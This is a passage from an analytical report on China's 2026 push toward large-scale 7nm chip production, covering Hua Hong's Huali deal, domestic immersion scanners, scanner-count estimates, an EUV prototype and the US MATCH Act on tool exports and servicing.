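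The listed company, Hua Hong Grace, completed its purchase of Huali in September, but it probably did not acquire the 7nm line. When Hua Hong Grace announced the plan in 2025, Huali ran both Fab 5 and Fab 6. The assets for sale were Fab 5's, which Huali was separating from the rest of its business, according to uSMART's *明起停牌!1300億芯片巨頭大動作,擬購買華力微控股權* (2025). Fab 5 makes chips at 65/55nm and 40nm, as Hua Hong's own factories do. Hua Hong Group had promised to end this overlap within three years of the listed company's 2023 debut in Shanghai, and TrendForce's *Hua Hong Seeks Controlling Stake in HLMC* (2025) also gives this as a motive for the purchase.

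Hua Hong Grace paid 8.27 billion yuan, entirely in new shares. 黄 reports that the sellers were Hua Hong Group, two Shanghai investment funds and the second phase of the Big Fund. So state bodies exchanged shares in an unlisted factory for shares in a listed company that Shanghai already controlled.

The results since then also suggest that only Fab 5 moved. Hua Hong Grace had third-quarter revenue of $987 million and a gross margin of 24.6% with Huali included, compared with $803 million and 19.9% without it, according to *半导体巨头华虹宏力三季报大爆发！并入华力微后净利大增136%，Q4指引再向好* (黄, 2026). Huali therefore contributed about $184 million at a gross margin of roughly 45%. A new 7nm line with low yields and expensive machines would have pulled that margin down. The acquired business can make about 38,000 wafers a month, according to TrendForce, so its revenue was about $1,600 per wafer of capacity, a plausible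 price for wafers of mature chips.

The company's research spending also suggests that it is not developing a 7nm process. It spent 429 million yuan on research in the third quarter of 2026, 25% less than a year earlier with Huali counted in both periods (华虹宏力, *2026年第三季度报告*, 2026), and a company developing such a process would be unlikely to cut its research that much. When President Bai Peng commented on demand, he named microcontrollers, flash memory, power management and power devices, all of them mature products. The company's plans also include chips that carry data with light (Li, *Hua Hong Grace eyes silicon photonics expansion*, 2026).

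Hua Hong Grace also raised about 7.56 billion yuan in connection with the deal. It sold 59 million new shares at 128.06 yuan each and registered them on 3 December, according to its listing notice, 华虹宏力 (2026). Reuters had described this money in March as funding for technological upgrades and research at Huali. If the listed company owns only Fab 5, little of the money is likely to reach the 7nm line at Fab 6. Hua Hong Group remains the parent of both, but its listed subsidiary's results can't show whether the 7nm project is on schedule.

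### The mature-node expansion in Wuxi

Hua Hong's largest published projects are in Wuxi, west of Shanghai, and make no 7nm chips. The second phase, Fab 9, has a planned capacity of 83,000 wafers a month. *华虹宏力及子公司拟合计逾21亿美元增资无锡三期 建12英寸特色工艺晶圆产线* (陈, 2026) reported that all its equipment was in place by the end of June and that the company aimed to reach full capacity by the end of September. In November, *华虹宏力：坚定看好中国晶圆代工行业和本土半导体产业链的发展前景* (第一财经, 2026) reported that output was rising smoothly.

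A third phase will add about 55,000 wafers a month. 黄 (2026), in *为了“把握半导体行业发展机遇” ！56亿元募资改道无锡三期，华虹宏力加码12英寸特色工艺*, puts its cost at $6.95 billion, with $4.17 billion from the owners and the rest from lenders. Hua Hong Grace and its subsidiary will hold 51%, a Wuxi city investment company 20%, a fund connected with the Big Fund's third phase 15%, and a policy-finance company of the China Development Bank 14%. The company plans to finish the line in December 2027. 钛媒体's *华虹宏力：无锡三期项目目前仍在设备搬入和产线调试阶段* reported that the company said on 4 December 2026 that it was still moving in equipment and adjusting the line.

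Together the two phases have room for 138,000 wafers a month, more than the first national target for advanced chips, but this capacity is easy to confuse with the advanced capacity that the target covers. ChinaTechNews' *Wuxi Pours 6 Billion Yuan into Massive Huahong Chip Expansion* (2026) calls the third phase an expansion of "advanced chip foundry operations" but also describes the factory as a specialty-process plant. Such plants compete on particular features, such as memory that keeps its contents without power or circuits that withstand high voltages, and gain little from the smallest transistors.

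Wuxi may compete with the 7nm plan for resources, since money the Big Fund spends there is not available for 7nm production. Hua Hong also has little reason to neglect its older products. Its factories ran at more than 100% of their estimated capacity in the third quarter while prices and shipments rose, according to 凤凰网's *华虹宏力在芯片股普跌中涨6.86%* (2026).

### PengXinWei, Dongguan Guangmao and JHICC

Nikkei Asia describes another group of companies in southern China preparing to make chips, some of them advanced, for AI data centres. PengXinWei has become a key research base for Huawei's chip development and runs pilot lines, which process small numbers of wafers so engineers can test new steps and machines. These lines can speed up process development, but they add little to national output unless the company builds a full-scale factory around them.

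Dongguan Guangmao Technologies is more like a future mass producer. It was founded in late 2023 and is backed by Huawei and the city government of Dongguan, in Guangdong. Nikkei Asia reports that it aims to make chips more advanced than 10nm, but does not give a start date or planned capacity. A company this young has to hire engineers, equip a factory and obtain or develop a process at the same time, although Huawei's experience with SMIC's 7nm chips could help.

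The links to Huawei are known mainly from anonymous sources who spoke to journalists. Huawei denies that it plans factories of its own. Their accounts and the denial could both be true if Huawei supplies engineers, orders and equipment while local governments own the plants. TechInsights found that imported equipment is increasingly going to Guangdong, which fits the reports of new factories there, but the province also has plants that make older chips.

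It is unclear whether any of the three plants for Huawei's AI chips that the Financial Times described in August 2025 belong to the Huawei-linked companies. According to that report, the plants would eventually produce more than SMIC's comparable lines, so whether China reaches 100,000 wafers a month could depend on the Huawei-linked group. Less public information is available about this group than about SMIC and Hua Hong, whose listed companies report their total capacity every quarter.

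Chinese companies now use JHICC (Fujian Jinhua), a former memory chip maker on a US blacklist, to test new equipment and materials on a working production line. The Nikkei Asia article discusses JHICC alongside the Huawei-linked companies but doesn't describe a specific tie to Huawei or suggest that JHICC will make 7nm chips itself.

Toolmakers need to test their machines on a production line because a machine that works in the laboratory may still damage wafers or drift out of adjustment in continuous use. Factories are reluctant to take that risk with customers' orders. An SMIC founder and the chief executive of AMEC, a Chinese maker of etching machines, have urged factories to run more trials, according to Tom's Hardware's *SMIC founder and AMEC CEO urge Chinese fabs*. AMEC says SMIC has bought at least 800 of its tools. Trials at JHICC could lead to substitutes for some of the supporting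 machines that SMIC lacks, although toolmakers would still have to show that a machine that passes there works at 7nm.

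## 2026: Chinese-made lithography machines and how many the targets need

SMIC prints its 7nm chips with immersion scanners from ASML, and until 2026 no Chinese company was known to sell a comparable machine. On 27 July 2026, The Information's *China Begins Mass Production of Homegrown DUV Chip Tools* reported that a state-backed company in Shanghai had begun making immersion scanners. Potkin's *China starts production of home-grown immersion DUV chipmaking tools*, published by Reuters the next day, identified the company as Shanghai Aishengna Electronic Technology Group. The company planned to build about five machines in 2026 and roughly 20 in 2027, with the first ones going to SMIC, Hua Hong and the memory maker CXMT. "Mass production" overstates the 2026 output, since ASML expects to ship about 130 immersion scanners that year.

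### Aishengna, SMEE and Yuliangsheng

Aishengna was founded in August 2023 and has 7 billion yuan ($1.0 billion) in registered capital. Its two shareholders, Shanghai Electric Holding and a subsidiary of Shanghai International Trust, are both state-owned. It has no website and has published nothing about its operations. Potkin relies on one unnamed source to identify the company, who said it had absorbed teams from two other lithography companies, Yuliangsheng and Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE). Public records offer some support, since Aishengna and Yuliangsheng share an address in Shanghai.

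SMEE has been trying to build DUV scanners since 2002, with little commercial success. According to AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*, SMEE earned about $50 million in the early 2010s from a machine using 248 nm light, then discontinued it for lack of interest. In 2011 it built a prototype of a 193 nm scanner for 90nm chips. AI Futures Project found no commercial sales of that model, although Tom's Hardware describes it as in mass production by May 2025. Nikkei Asia's *Can China build its own ASML?* cites an equipment executive who said an SMEE machine still didn't work properly after a year in a customer's factory. In late 2023 an SMEE shareholder announced that the company had developed a 28nm immersion scanner, but soon deleted the post.

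SMEE has done better with simpler machines, mainly for packaging chips. It spun off that business in 2025 as AMIES, which claims to have about 500 machines in use. Industry sources told Raaijmakers (*Precision makes headlines, productivity wins markets*, 2026) that these machines perform at least as well as the market leader's.

Yuliangsheng was founded in 2022 and is an affiliate of SiCarrier, a toolmaker backed by Huawei. SMIC began testing a Yuliangsheng immersion scanner in September 2025. The Financial Times compared the design to ASML's NXT:1950i, a model from 2008. Nikkei Asia reported that SMEE was already lending Yuliangsheng staff and technical help, so Aishengna may have formalised an existing collaboration.

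It is unclear how many machines have reached customers. On 30 July, DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026) reported that Aishengna had delivered its first five and that chipmakers had begun testing them. Reuters and The Information had expected deliveries only by the end of the year, and five machines was the entire planned output for 2026. Neither Aishengna nor its customers seem to have confirmed the report by early December.

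### What is known about the machines

The new scanner reportedly prints 28nm-class features in one exposure and could reach 7nm with multiple patterning, as ASML's machines do at SMIC. Aishengna has not disclosed the scanner's throughput (wafers exposed per hour), overlay or reliability. Potkin's source said the machine needed more testing and was still far from matching ASML's.

JP Morgan analysts discounted the news, writing that building a few immersion scanners is different from building ones fit for volume production, where "yield, overlay, throughput and reliability over thousands of wafer runs" matter. All About Industries' *China plans delivery of five own DUV lithography machines this year* likewise treats the first deliveries as a test phase.

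Throughput is hard to raise because an immersion scanner has to hold water under the lens while the wafer moves quickly beneath it. At higher speeds, bubbles form in the water and blur the pattern, and droplets are left behind on the wafer. The first wafers from ASML's immersion prototypes had more than 30,000 defects, and ASML needed years to solve the problem. Raaijmakers suspects that a Chinese machine currently processes only a handful of wafers per hour. He puts the minimum for commercial use at around 100, and ASML's best scanners process more than 300.

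He guessed the figure for the Chinese machine from ASML's history. He also doubts that an unknown company could suddenly build a production-ready scanner, but that objection is weaker if Aishengna has taken over the engineers of SMEE and Yuliangsheng.

A Chinese scanner must also work alongside the ASML machines a factory already has. Each scanner distorts the pattern slightly in its own way, but layers printed on different machines have to line up. Raaijmakers thinks this is one reason the Japanese company Nikon has won so little of the immersion market, even though its scanners are cheaper than ASML's and at least as capable. Chinese factories could partly avoid the problem by using domestic scanners for less demanding layers or older chips and keeping their ASML machines for the finest layers.

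CSIS's *Breakthroughs or Boasts?* also gives reason for caution, noting that rumours of Chinese lithography advances, including 5nm capability, have circulated for years and proved false. The Aishengna report is better supported than those rumours, because two news organisations had their own sources and SMIC had reportedly been testing a related machine for months.

### Imported parts and supplies

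Most of the scanner's components are Chinese, but some critical ones come from Japan, according to Tom's Hardware's *China begins mass production of homegrown immersion chipmaking machines in major breakthrough*. Delays at local suppliers have held back output in 2026. The reports don't identify the Japanese parts, but lasers and precision optics are likely candidates because Chinese substitutes for both are weak. The Chinese company RSLaser has a prototype 193 nm laser, but it is meant for 90nm- and 65nm-class scanners.

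Even with a Chinese-made scanner, lithography would still depend on equipment and chemicals that China mostly imports. A machine called a track coats each wafer with photoresist before exposure and develops it afterwards, and it must keep pace with the scanner. Tokyo Electron had 89% of the world market for tracks in 2022, according to Tom's Hardware's *Shanghai Aishengna named as the maker of China's first domestic immersion DUV* (2026). The Chinese supplier Kingsemi has reached 28nm-class tracks and is working on 14nm. Chinese companies have less than 1% of the market for immersion photoresist, most of which comes from Japan.

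### Forecasts for domestic immersion scanners

The Swiss bank UBS expects China to produce immersion scanners in volume within two to five years, according to TrendForce's *China’s DUV Could Reach High-Volume Production in 2–5 Years* (2026). UBS bases this partly on a surge in Chinese patents for light sources and lasers, and thinks China is about where ASML was in 2004.

AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gave a later date in June 2026, before the Aishengna news. It used ASML's history in two ways:

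- It treated Yuliangsheng's 2025 prototype as equivalent to an ASML machine of 2007. ASML needed eight more years to ship the 7nm-capable NXT:1980Di, and TSMC began 7nm production 11 years after 2007. Adding these periods to 2025 gives 2033 to 2036.
- It measured the 27 to 30 years that the global industry took to get from early DUV machines to 7nm production, and added them to milestones in SMEE's history. This gives 2032 to 2038.

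Its central estimate is 2035. The two forecasts differ partly because UBS's is for producing the scanners, while AI Futures Project's is for using them to make 7nm chips on a large scale. ASML's timetable may also be a poor guide to China's. China could be faster because its chipmakers want a 7nm scanner now and its engineers can study a finished example, whereas ASML had little reason to finish one before its customers were ready to make 7nm chips. But China could also be slower, because ASML had far better suppliers.

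Chinese chipmakers' choices will affect the date too, since toolmakers improve their machines by watching them run in a factory. AI Futures Project thinks a factory that can get an ASML scanner will nearly always prefer it. The pseudonymous @lithos_graphein (2026), an engineer with 30 years in lithography, argues in *Lithography War* that continued ASML sales will keep Chinese scanners out of advanced factories and that forecasts of 2030 are wrong. That may underestimate the influence of the government, which requires new plants to buy at least half their equipment from Chinese suppliers and so creates demand even for inferior machines.

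### How many scanners the targets require

The number of immersion scanners needed for a given output is:

scanners = (wafers per month × immersion exposures per wafer) ÷ (wafers per hour × hours per month × effective use)

Effective use is the share of the month that a scanner spends exposing production wafers at its rated speed. The rest goes to maintenance, adjustment, test wafers and waiting. Chipmakers don't publish this share, so the calculation below assumes 60% to 80%. A month has about 730 hours, and an ASML NXT:1980i exposes about 250 wafers an hour.

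The number of exposures is the most uncertain input. Tom's Hardware cites a comparison that counts roughly 19 multiple-patterning masks for a 7nm process without EUV. That is a minimum, because the count stops at the second metal layer. ASML's 2016 count was 34 lithography steps. Its matching figure for a process that used only EUV was nine, far fewer than the number of layers in a chip, so both ASML counts probably cover only the finest layers. Some of the remaining layers need immersion scanners, while others can use cheaper dry ones. The table therefore includes a third value, 60, which is an assumption.

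For example, a factory that processes 100,000 wafers a month, with 34 exposures each, needs 3.4 million exposures a month. A scanner that handles 250 wafers an hour for 60% of the 730 hours in a month makes about 109,500 exposures, so the factory needs about 31 scanners. If the scanners run 80% of the time, it needs about 23.

| Scanner speed | Immersion exposures per wafer | Scanners for 100,000 wafers a month | Scanners for 600,000 wafers a month |
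|---|---|---|---|
| 250 wafers an hour (NXT:1980i) | 19 | 13–17 | 78–104 |
| 250 wafers an hour | 34 | 23–31 | 140–186 |
| 250 wafers an hour | 60 (assumed) | 41–55 | 247–329 |
| 100 wafers an hour (slower machine) | 19 | 33–43 | 195–260 |
| 100 wafers an hour | 34 | 58–78 | 349–466 |
| 100 wafers an hour | 60 (assumed) | 103–137 | 616–822 |

The 600,000 column is based on the assumption that the 2030 target adds 500,000 wafers a month to the first 100,000. If the 500,000 were an annual figure, the total would be about 142,000 wafers a month, and 33 to 44 ASML scanners would be enough at 34 exposures per wafer.

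The same formula suggests that SMIC needs few scanners for its current 7nm production. At the 45,000 wafers a month that SemiAnalysis estimates, SMIC would need 10 to 14 scanners if each wafer takes 34 exposures, and 18 to 25 if each takes 60. SMIC's denser N+3 process requires more exposures than N+2, so SMIC will need more scanners as it moves production to N+3.

The number of wafers Chinese scanners could support depends almost entirely on their speed. If Aishengna builds all 25 machines planned for 2026 and 2027, and chipmakers use every one for 7nm wafers that each need 34 exposures, the machines could support 32,000 to 43,000 wafers a month at 100 wafers an hour. That is a large part of the first target. At 5 wafers an hour, which is roughly Raaijmakers' "handful", the same machines could support about 2,000 a month. Even the faster case is optimistic for 2027, because machines delivered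 that year would first go through months of testing, and some will go to CXMT for memory.

### ASML's scanners in China

China already has many more immersion scanners than its 7nm lines use. @lithos_graphein estimates that 350 are in operation, worth more than $25 billion, but does not explain how they arrived at that number. Larger figures in the press include other machines. For instance, the 1,400 in TMTPost's *ASML Has Installed 1,400 Lithography and Metrology Machines in China* (2023) include older lithography machines and measuring equipment.

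Sales records make a fleet of this size plausible. *Selling the Forges of the Future*, a report by the US House Select Committee on the CCP based partly on toolmakers' data, puts China's share of ASML's immersion scanner sales at 26% in 2022, 45% in 2023 and 70% in 2024. If ASML sold about 130 in 2024, as it did in 2025, roughly 90 went to China. The AI Futures Project counts about 180 DUV machines imported between 2021 and 2024, but doesn't specify whether this includes dry scanners. The rest of the 350 would have to be older machines or ones delivered since, and some probably belong to foreign-owned factories.

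Many of the scanners China bought recently can make 7nm chips. Chinese orders for the NXT:1980i nearly tripled between 2023 and 2024, while orders for the more advanced NXT:2050i and 2100i fell to zero because of export restrictions. The congressional committee accepts that the NXT:1980i can make 7nm chips in volume, though probably with lower efficiency and yield than newer scanners.

By these figures, the first target, 100,000 wafers a month, would take between 4% and 16% of the 350 machines. China should therefore have enough scanners to reach it, provided that the machines keep running and their owners can assign enough of them to advanced chips. The machines might not keep running if servicing ended, as a US bill proposes.

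At 600,000 wafers a month, the requirement rises to between 22% and 94% of the fleet, and other factories need those scanners too, memory makers most of all. Tom's Hardware expects CXMT to reach about 350,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026, and CXMT also uses immersion scanners with multiple patterning because it has no EUV machines. If each memory wafer needed 10 immersion exposures (an invented figure), CXMT would need 24 to 32 scanners as fast as the NXT:1980i. At the same rate, Chinese DRAM makers together would need 96 to 128 to produce the 1.4 million wafers a month that Epoch AI cites for 2030. Foundries also use immersion scanners to make 28nm chips, which are in short supply as well. Some of the older scanners may be too inaccurate for 7nm.

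China would therefore have to add scanners to reach the 2030 target. Adding capacity for 500,000 wafers a month over three years, at 34 exposures per wafer, would take 39 to 52 machines a year if they were as fast as the NXT:1980i. If they processed 100 wafers an hour, it would take 97 to 129 a year, or five to six times the number Aishengna plans to build in 2027.

ASML can still sell China the NXT:1980i under Dutch licences, but its sales there have fallen. China's share of ASML's system sales dropped from 19% in the first quarter of 2026 to 14% in the second, according to TrendForce. ASML's second-quarter revenue was €9.3 billion, including €2.8 billion from servicing and upgrades. The remaining €6.5 billion came from systems, so China's 14% was about €900 million, or just over $1 billion.

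An immersion scanner costs roughly $70 million (the average value of the 350 machines) to $90 million (the price TrendForce gives for a new one). If China had spent the whole sum on immersion scanners, it would have bought 12 to 15 in the quarter, a rate of 48 to 60 a year. The true number is lower because Chinese companies also buy dry scanners. Many of the immersion scanners they do buy will go to memory and mature-node factories.

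At the current pace, ASML's sales would barely cover the 2030 target even if every machine went to advanced logic. Money is a smaller obstacle. The 140 to 186 scanners in the table's middle case would cost about $10 billion to $17 billion over several years, and chipmakers in China spent more than $49 billion on all equipment in 2024 alone. ASML also plans to raise its capacity for immersion scanners by 30% in 2027 and is considering another 30% for 2028. Unless Chinese scanners improve quickly, China's ability to reach the 2030 target therefore depends heavily on export licences.

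### Etching, deposition and metrology

Chinese toolmakers have advanced further in other steps of production. Tom's Hardware reports figures from China's semiconductor industry association for 2025:

| Type of equipment | Chinese suppliers' share of purchases in China |
|---|---|
| Etching and thin-film deposition | Over 40% |
| Metrology (measurement and inspection) | 25% |
| Lithography | 18% |
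| All chipmaking equipment | 35% |

The 18% for lithography consists mostly of machines for packaging and older chips, so it is a poor measure of Chinese suppliers' role at 7nm. The other shares also cover factories of every kind, so the 40% share in etching may not hold on a 7nm line, where the requirements are stricter and the government relaxes its purchasing rule.

Naura, which makes etching, deposition and other machines, was the world's fifth-largest chip equipment company by sales in 2025, ahead of the US inspection specialist KLA. Its revenue in the first nine months of that year was 27.1 billion yuan, up from 6.05 billion in all of 2020. It has also begun to develop lithography machines. AMEC, best known for etching, increased both revenue and net profit by more than 30% in 2025. ACM Research specialises in wafer-cleaning machines and had revenue of $901 million. SiCarrier has the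 widest ambitions, and showed about 30 machines for etching, deposition, measurement and testing at a trade fair in March 2025.

These companies benefit from unusually close cooperation with their customers. An engineer at Naura told Nikkei Asia that chipmakers share the settings and data from their foreign machines so that Chinese suppliers can tune their own. Chipmakers also buy some foreign machines just to take them apart. SMIC and CXMT have both suffered significant yield losses from domestic equipment but have continued the trials.

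Progress in etching and deposition is especially useful for 7nm production because multiple patterning depends on both. Foreign metrology equipment may be harder to replace, since a factory has to measure the lines after every pass and Chinese suppliers have only a quarter of the metrology market. SMIC already had too few supporting machines in 2026 to use all its key equipment.

### The EUV prototype

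China is also trying to build EUV scanners, which would greatly reduce the number of passes. In December 2025 Reuters reported that a government-run project had completed a prototype early that year in a high-security Shenzhen laboratory. The machine fills nearly an entire factory floor and generates EUV light, but had not yet produced a working chip. Huawei helps coordinate the project, which employs more than 3,000 researchers according to Tom's Hardware.

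The team built the prototype partly from components of older ASML machines and parts bought second-hand through intermediaries. About 100 recent graduates take components apart and work out how to copy them. Sources in the project told Reuters that the prototype would have been nearly impossible without the knowledge of former ASML employees. A production line, unlike a prototype, needs a steady supply of identical parts. Each ASML machine has more than 100,000 components, and ASML's supplier Carl Zeiss SMT makes the necessary mirrors only for ASML.

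China's EUV light sources also lag behind ASML's. ASML fires a laser at tiny droplets of tin, turning them into a plasma that emits EUV light. A Chinese team led by Lin Nan, who worked at ASML until 2021, has converted 3.42% of the laser's energy into EUV light, while a commercial machine needs about 5.5%. A group at the Harbin Institute of Technology uses a laser-assisted electrical discharge and has reached about 100 watts, compared with about 600 watts in ASML's production machines. With a sixth of the light, each exposure takes about six times as long if the resist and optics are the same. AI Futures Project also says Chinese companies have barely started work on EUV photoresists.

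The government wants the prototype to produce working chips by 2028, but people close to the project told Reuters that 2030 was more realistic. Commercial production would probably take much longer. ASML shipped its first EUV sample machines in 2006, and TSMC and Samsung did not use the technology for commercial chips until 2019. AI Futures Project compares the Chinese prototype with ASML's early machines and estimates large-scale production of 5nm chips in 2037 to 2039. Its estimates based on the industry's overall development range from 2038 to 2044.

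China could be faster than ASML was because it knows which approach worked. For example, ASML tried xenon as the fuel for its light source before it settled on tin. Stolen trade secrets, state funding and AI research tools could save more time. But a weaker supplier base slows China down, as do export controls on the other machines that a 5nm factory needs.

In September 2026, UBS still considered a Chinese EUV scanner unlikely within the next decade, and TrendForce again said the prototype had not made a working chip. Even if the project meets its own 2028 target, it will have two years to turn a single experimental machine into a product, build dozens of them and install them in factories. The wafers planned for 2030 will almost certainly have to come from DUV scanners.

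## April to December 2026: the American bill on chipmaking tools and servicing

Dutch licences still allow ASML to sell older immersion scanners to China, and ASML can service the machines it has already delivered. A bill in the US Congress, the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act, would restrict both. Senators Pete Ricketts, a Republican, and Andy Kim, a Democrat, announced it on 2 April 2026, with Representative Michael Baumgartner, a Republican, leading the House version. By early December congressional leaders had reportedly agreed to put it into the annual defence bill, but Congress had not passed the Act by 5 December.

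### Machines, companies and servicing

The original text of the U.S. House's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026) would stop sales to China of any chipmaking tool that China cannot make in high volume and to the market leader's standard. US officials would draw up the list of tools, but the bill puts all immersion scanners, including the NXT:1980i, on it from the start, "regardless of overlay or other performance characteristics". Exporters would need a US or allied licence, which governments would refuse as a matter of policy, so the requirement amounts to a ban. Foreign companies' existing factories in China would be exempt.

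Stricter rules would apply to the factories of five companies: SMIC, Huawei, Hua Hong and the memory makers CXMT and YMTC. Suppliers could not send these factories any item under US jurisdiction, even if China makes something similar. The rules would also cover the factories of the five companies' subsidiaries, affiliates, joint ventures and partners in technology-transfer agreements, and any factory that one of the five has ever owned or that manufactures at its direction. Huali would be covered through Hua Hong Group. Dongguan Guangmao and PengXinWei probably would be too, if officials could establish their links to Huawei. The same rules would apply to the factories of every Chinese toolmaker, so companies such as Naura and SMEE would lose imported parts.

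The bill defines servicing to include software updates, staff training, remote troubleshooting and advice on adjusting the manufacturing process, as well as installation, calibration and repair. Servicing at any of these factories would also need a licence, which officials would refuse.

### Control by factory, by company and by country

The US already restricts equipment sales based on what a factory makes, under its 2022 controls, and on who owns it, under the Entity List. The MATCH Act would keep both types of control and add a third that applies to a machine regardless of who in China is buying it. The table shows how each type, used alone, would apply to the sale of an immersion scanner.

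| Buyer in China | Control by factory | Control by company | Countrywide control |
|---|---|---|---|
| SMIC's 7nm lines | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
| SMIC plant that makes only 28nm chips | Allowed | Blocked | Blocked |
| New Chinese company making 28nm chips, with no known ties to a listed one | Allowed | Allowed | Blocked |
| Existing foreign-owned 28nm plant | Allowed | Allowed | Exempt |

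Senator Pete Ricketts called the existing rules a patchwork that China "easily bypasses using front companies" (Office of Senator Pete Ricketts, *Ricketts, Kim to Introduce MATCH Act*, 2026). With a countrywide control, officials could block a sale without first working out who is behind a new company. The control would also cover transfers inside China, so a 28nm factory would need a licence to hand its scanner to a 7nm line, though US officials would have trouble detecting such a transfer.

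### The deadline for allies

The countrywide ban matters little unless the Netherlands and Japan apply it too, because their companies make the immersion scanners. The original bill would give US officials 150 days after enactment to persuade allied supplier countries to adopt the same controls or ones with the same practical effect. They could extend the deadline once, by up to 90 days, if an ally was taking concrete steps toward doing so. If the ally still had not adopted such controls, the United States would itself impose them on that country's exports.

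The MATCH Act would do this through the foreign direct product rule, which extends US export law to goods made abroad with American technology. It would claim jurisdiction over any foreign product with any controlled American content, replacing the 25% threshold that left ASML's EUV machine beyond US jurisdiction in 2018. It would also cover products containing a chip that was presumably designed or made with American technology, and almost every modern machine contains one. ChinaTalk notes that if ASML or Tokyo Electron defied the rule, the United States could in theory fine them, seize their assets or cut them off from American technology.

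An ally could have the US controls lifted by adopting equivalent ones. If the ally later weakened its controls, US officials would have to reimpose theirs within 60 days.

### Changes in committee

The U.S. Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026), introduced on 13 April, closely follows the original House text but puts more weight on incentives for allies. It also counts China as making a tool itself only if Chinese suppliers can meet 75% of demand and advanced chipmakers elsewhere are willing to use the Chinese tool in place of the market leader's. Chinese suppliers' share of etching and deposition is just over 40%, well below the 75% threshold. Immersion scanners stay on the list regardless.

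Baumgartner replaced his own bill with a milder text, the U.S. House's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026). It gives allies 240 days and no longer names Huawei or Hua Hong. The strictest rules would apply to a Hua Hong factory only if it made advanced chips, so they would cover the 7nm line at Fab 6 but not the mature-node plants in Wuxi. According to AllMind AI's *U.S. lawmakers scale back bill targeting Chinese chipmaking*, the new text covers SMIC, CXMT and YMTC facilities that Washington already restricts, and it keeps the countrywide restriction on immersion scanners.

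On 22 April the committee approved the bill by 36 votes to 8, after adopting a further Baumgartner amendment by voice vote (House Foreign Affairs Committee, *Foreign Affairs Markup Summary*, 2026).

| | House bill, original | Senate bill | House committee substitute | Version reported in December |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time for allies to align | 150 days | 150 days | 240 days | 150 days |
| Possible extension | 90 days | 90 days | 60 days | Not reported |
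| Servicing at covered factories | Licence, with a policy of denial | Licence, with a policy of denial | Licence | US permission |
| Names Huawei and Hua Hong | Yes | Yes | No | Not reported |
| Expires | After five years | No expiry date | After five years | Not reported |

ChinaTalk argues that the act would make equipment controls almost permanent, because no later president could undo them alone. This argument applies more to the Senate bill than to the House versions, which would lapse after five years.

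### The defence bill

Supporters then tried to attach the measure to the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Baumgartner offered it on 16 June in the U.S. House's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), which still gave allies 240 days. In the Senate, the leaders' package of changes to the defence bill was to include the measure and two bills on AI chips, according to a 15 July news report on a supporter's website, the Office of Senator Jim Banks' *Tech* (2026). But Senate Democrats had just voted against starting debate on the bill because they opposed the Iran war and the bill's cost. The House passed its version later that month on a mostly party-line vote, as Breaking Defense's *House passes 2027 NDAA while measure remains stalled in the Senate* (2026) reported.

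Tim Scott held up agreement until December. He chairs the Senate Banking Committee, to which the Senate had referred the MATCH Act. On 3 December he backed the chip measures for the first time, according to Politico, quoted in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, described Scott as the last lawmaker whose approval the leaders needed and said they might release the full package within days.

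Both chambers still had to vote on that package, and the president had to sign it. A late change was also possible. In 2025 Nvidia lobbied, with White House support, to remove an earlier chip measure from the defence bill.

Faisal reports that negotiators had softened the servicing rules, so that ASML would need US permission to service restricted tools in China instead of being banned from doing so. The House committee had already made a similar change in April. The effect of this change depends on how the Commerce Department decides applications. It could refuse nearly all of them, which would have the same result as a ban. If it approved routine maintenance, existing scanners could keep running while China lost access to new ones.

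The committee text directs officials to certify that they review servicing applications "under the same standard", directly after a clause that presumes denial for equipment sales. The phrase could mean that the presumption applies to servicing too, or only that the United States and its allies must treat servicing the same way.

If the president signed the bill at the end of December 2026, the 150 days would end at the end of May 2027. Restrictions could therefore begin before February 2028, the latest date for China's reported target of 100,000 wafers.

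### What a scanner needs to keep running

ASML keeps engineers at Chinese factories to calibrate its scanners and replace worn parts. ChinaTalk cites the excimer laser, a gas-filled device that produces the scanner's 193 nm light. The laser comes from ASML's subsidiary Cymer or the Japanese company Gigaphoton, and replacing an exhausted one requires at least one ASML engineer.

Estimates of what would happen without this servicing vary widely. Some experts told ChinaTalk that the machines would all stop working within a year. The advocacy group FDD Action (2026), which supports the bill, expects Huawei's existing machines to become obsolete within a few years. ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese factories would "screech to a halt". ASML and Tokyo Electron hire many of their service engineers in China, and chipmakers could hire them directly. Those engineers would know the routine work, but they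 would lose access to ASML's software updates and specialists from abroad.

Parts would be harder to replace than people. ChinaTalk found the bill vague on whether Cymer and Gigaphoton could keep supplying lasers. The committee substitute makes a cutoff more likely because it lists "deep ultraviolet light sources" among the components officials must consider controlling. The Chinese alternative, RSLaser's 193 nm prototype, is meant for scanners that make much older chips. Factories could also buy copied parts from unauthorised dealers, or take parts from other scanners.

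Output would probably fall before the machines stopped working. If repairs cut a scanner's productive time from 60% of the month to 30%, the scanner would expose half as many wafers. A poorly calibrated scanner would also place patterns less accurately, which would lower the yield of a process that needs several exposures per layer.

Chinese chipmakers could protect 7nm production for a while by giving it the best of their scanners. Suppose half of the estimated 350 immersion scanners in China stopped working each year, an invented rate:

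| Time since servicing ended | Working scanners |
|---|---|
| Start | 350 |
| One year | 175 |
| Two years | 88 |
| Three years | 44 |

At 34 exposures per wafer, making 100,000 advanced wafers a month takes 23 to 31 scanners as fast as the NXT:1980i. Even 44 scanners would be enough, but almost none would remain for memory and 28nm chips. If the reported 2030 target means a total of 600,000 wafers a month, it requires 140 to 186 scanners, and China would have too few after two years. The outlook for 7nm production would be worse than estimated if the most accurate machines failed early, and better if parts from retired machines kept others running.

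American toolmakers have been unable to service machines in China's advanced factories since October 2022, yet SMIC went on to develop N+3 and expand its 7nm production. This partial precedent suggests Chinese factories can maintain some foreign equipment themselves. It is weaker evidence about scanners, because China has much better substitutes for etching and deposition machines than for them.

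### Preparations in Chinese factories

Chinese chipmakers have said little in public about how they would run ASML scanners without ASML. Their known preparations, such as SMIC's early purchases and the use of Naura's replacement parts in Lam's machines, concern chipmaking equipment in general.

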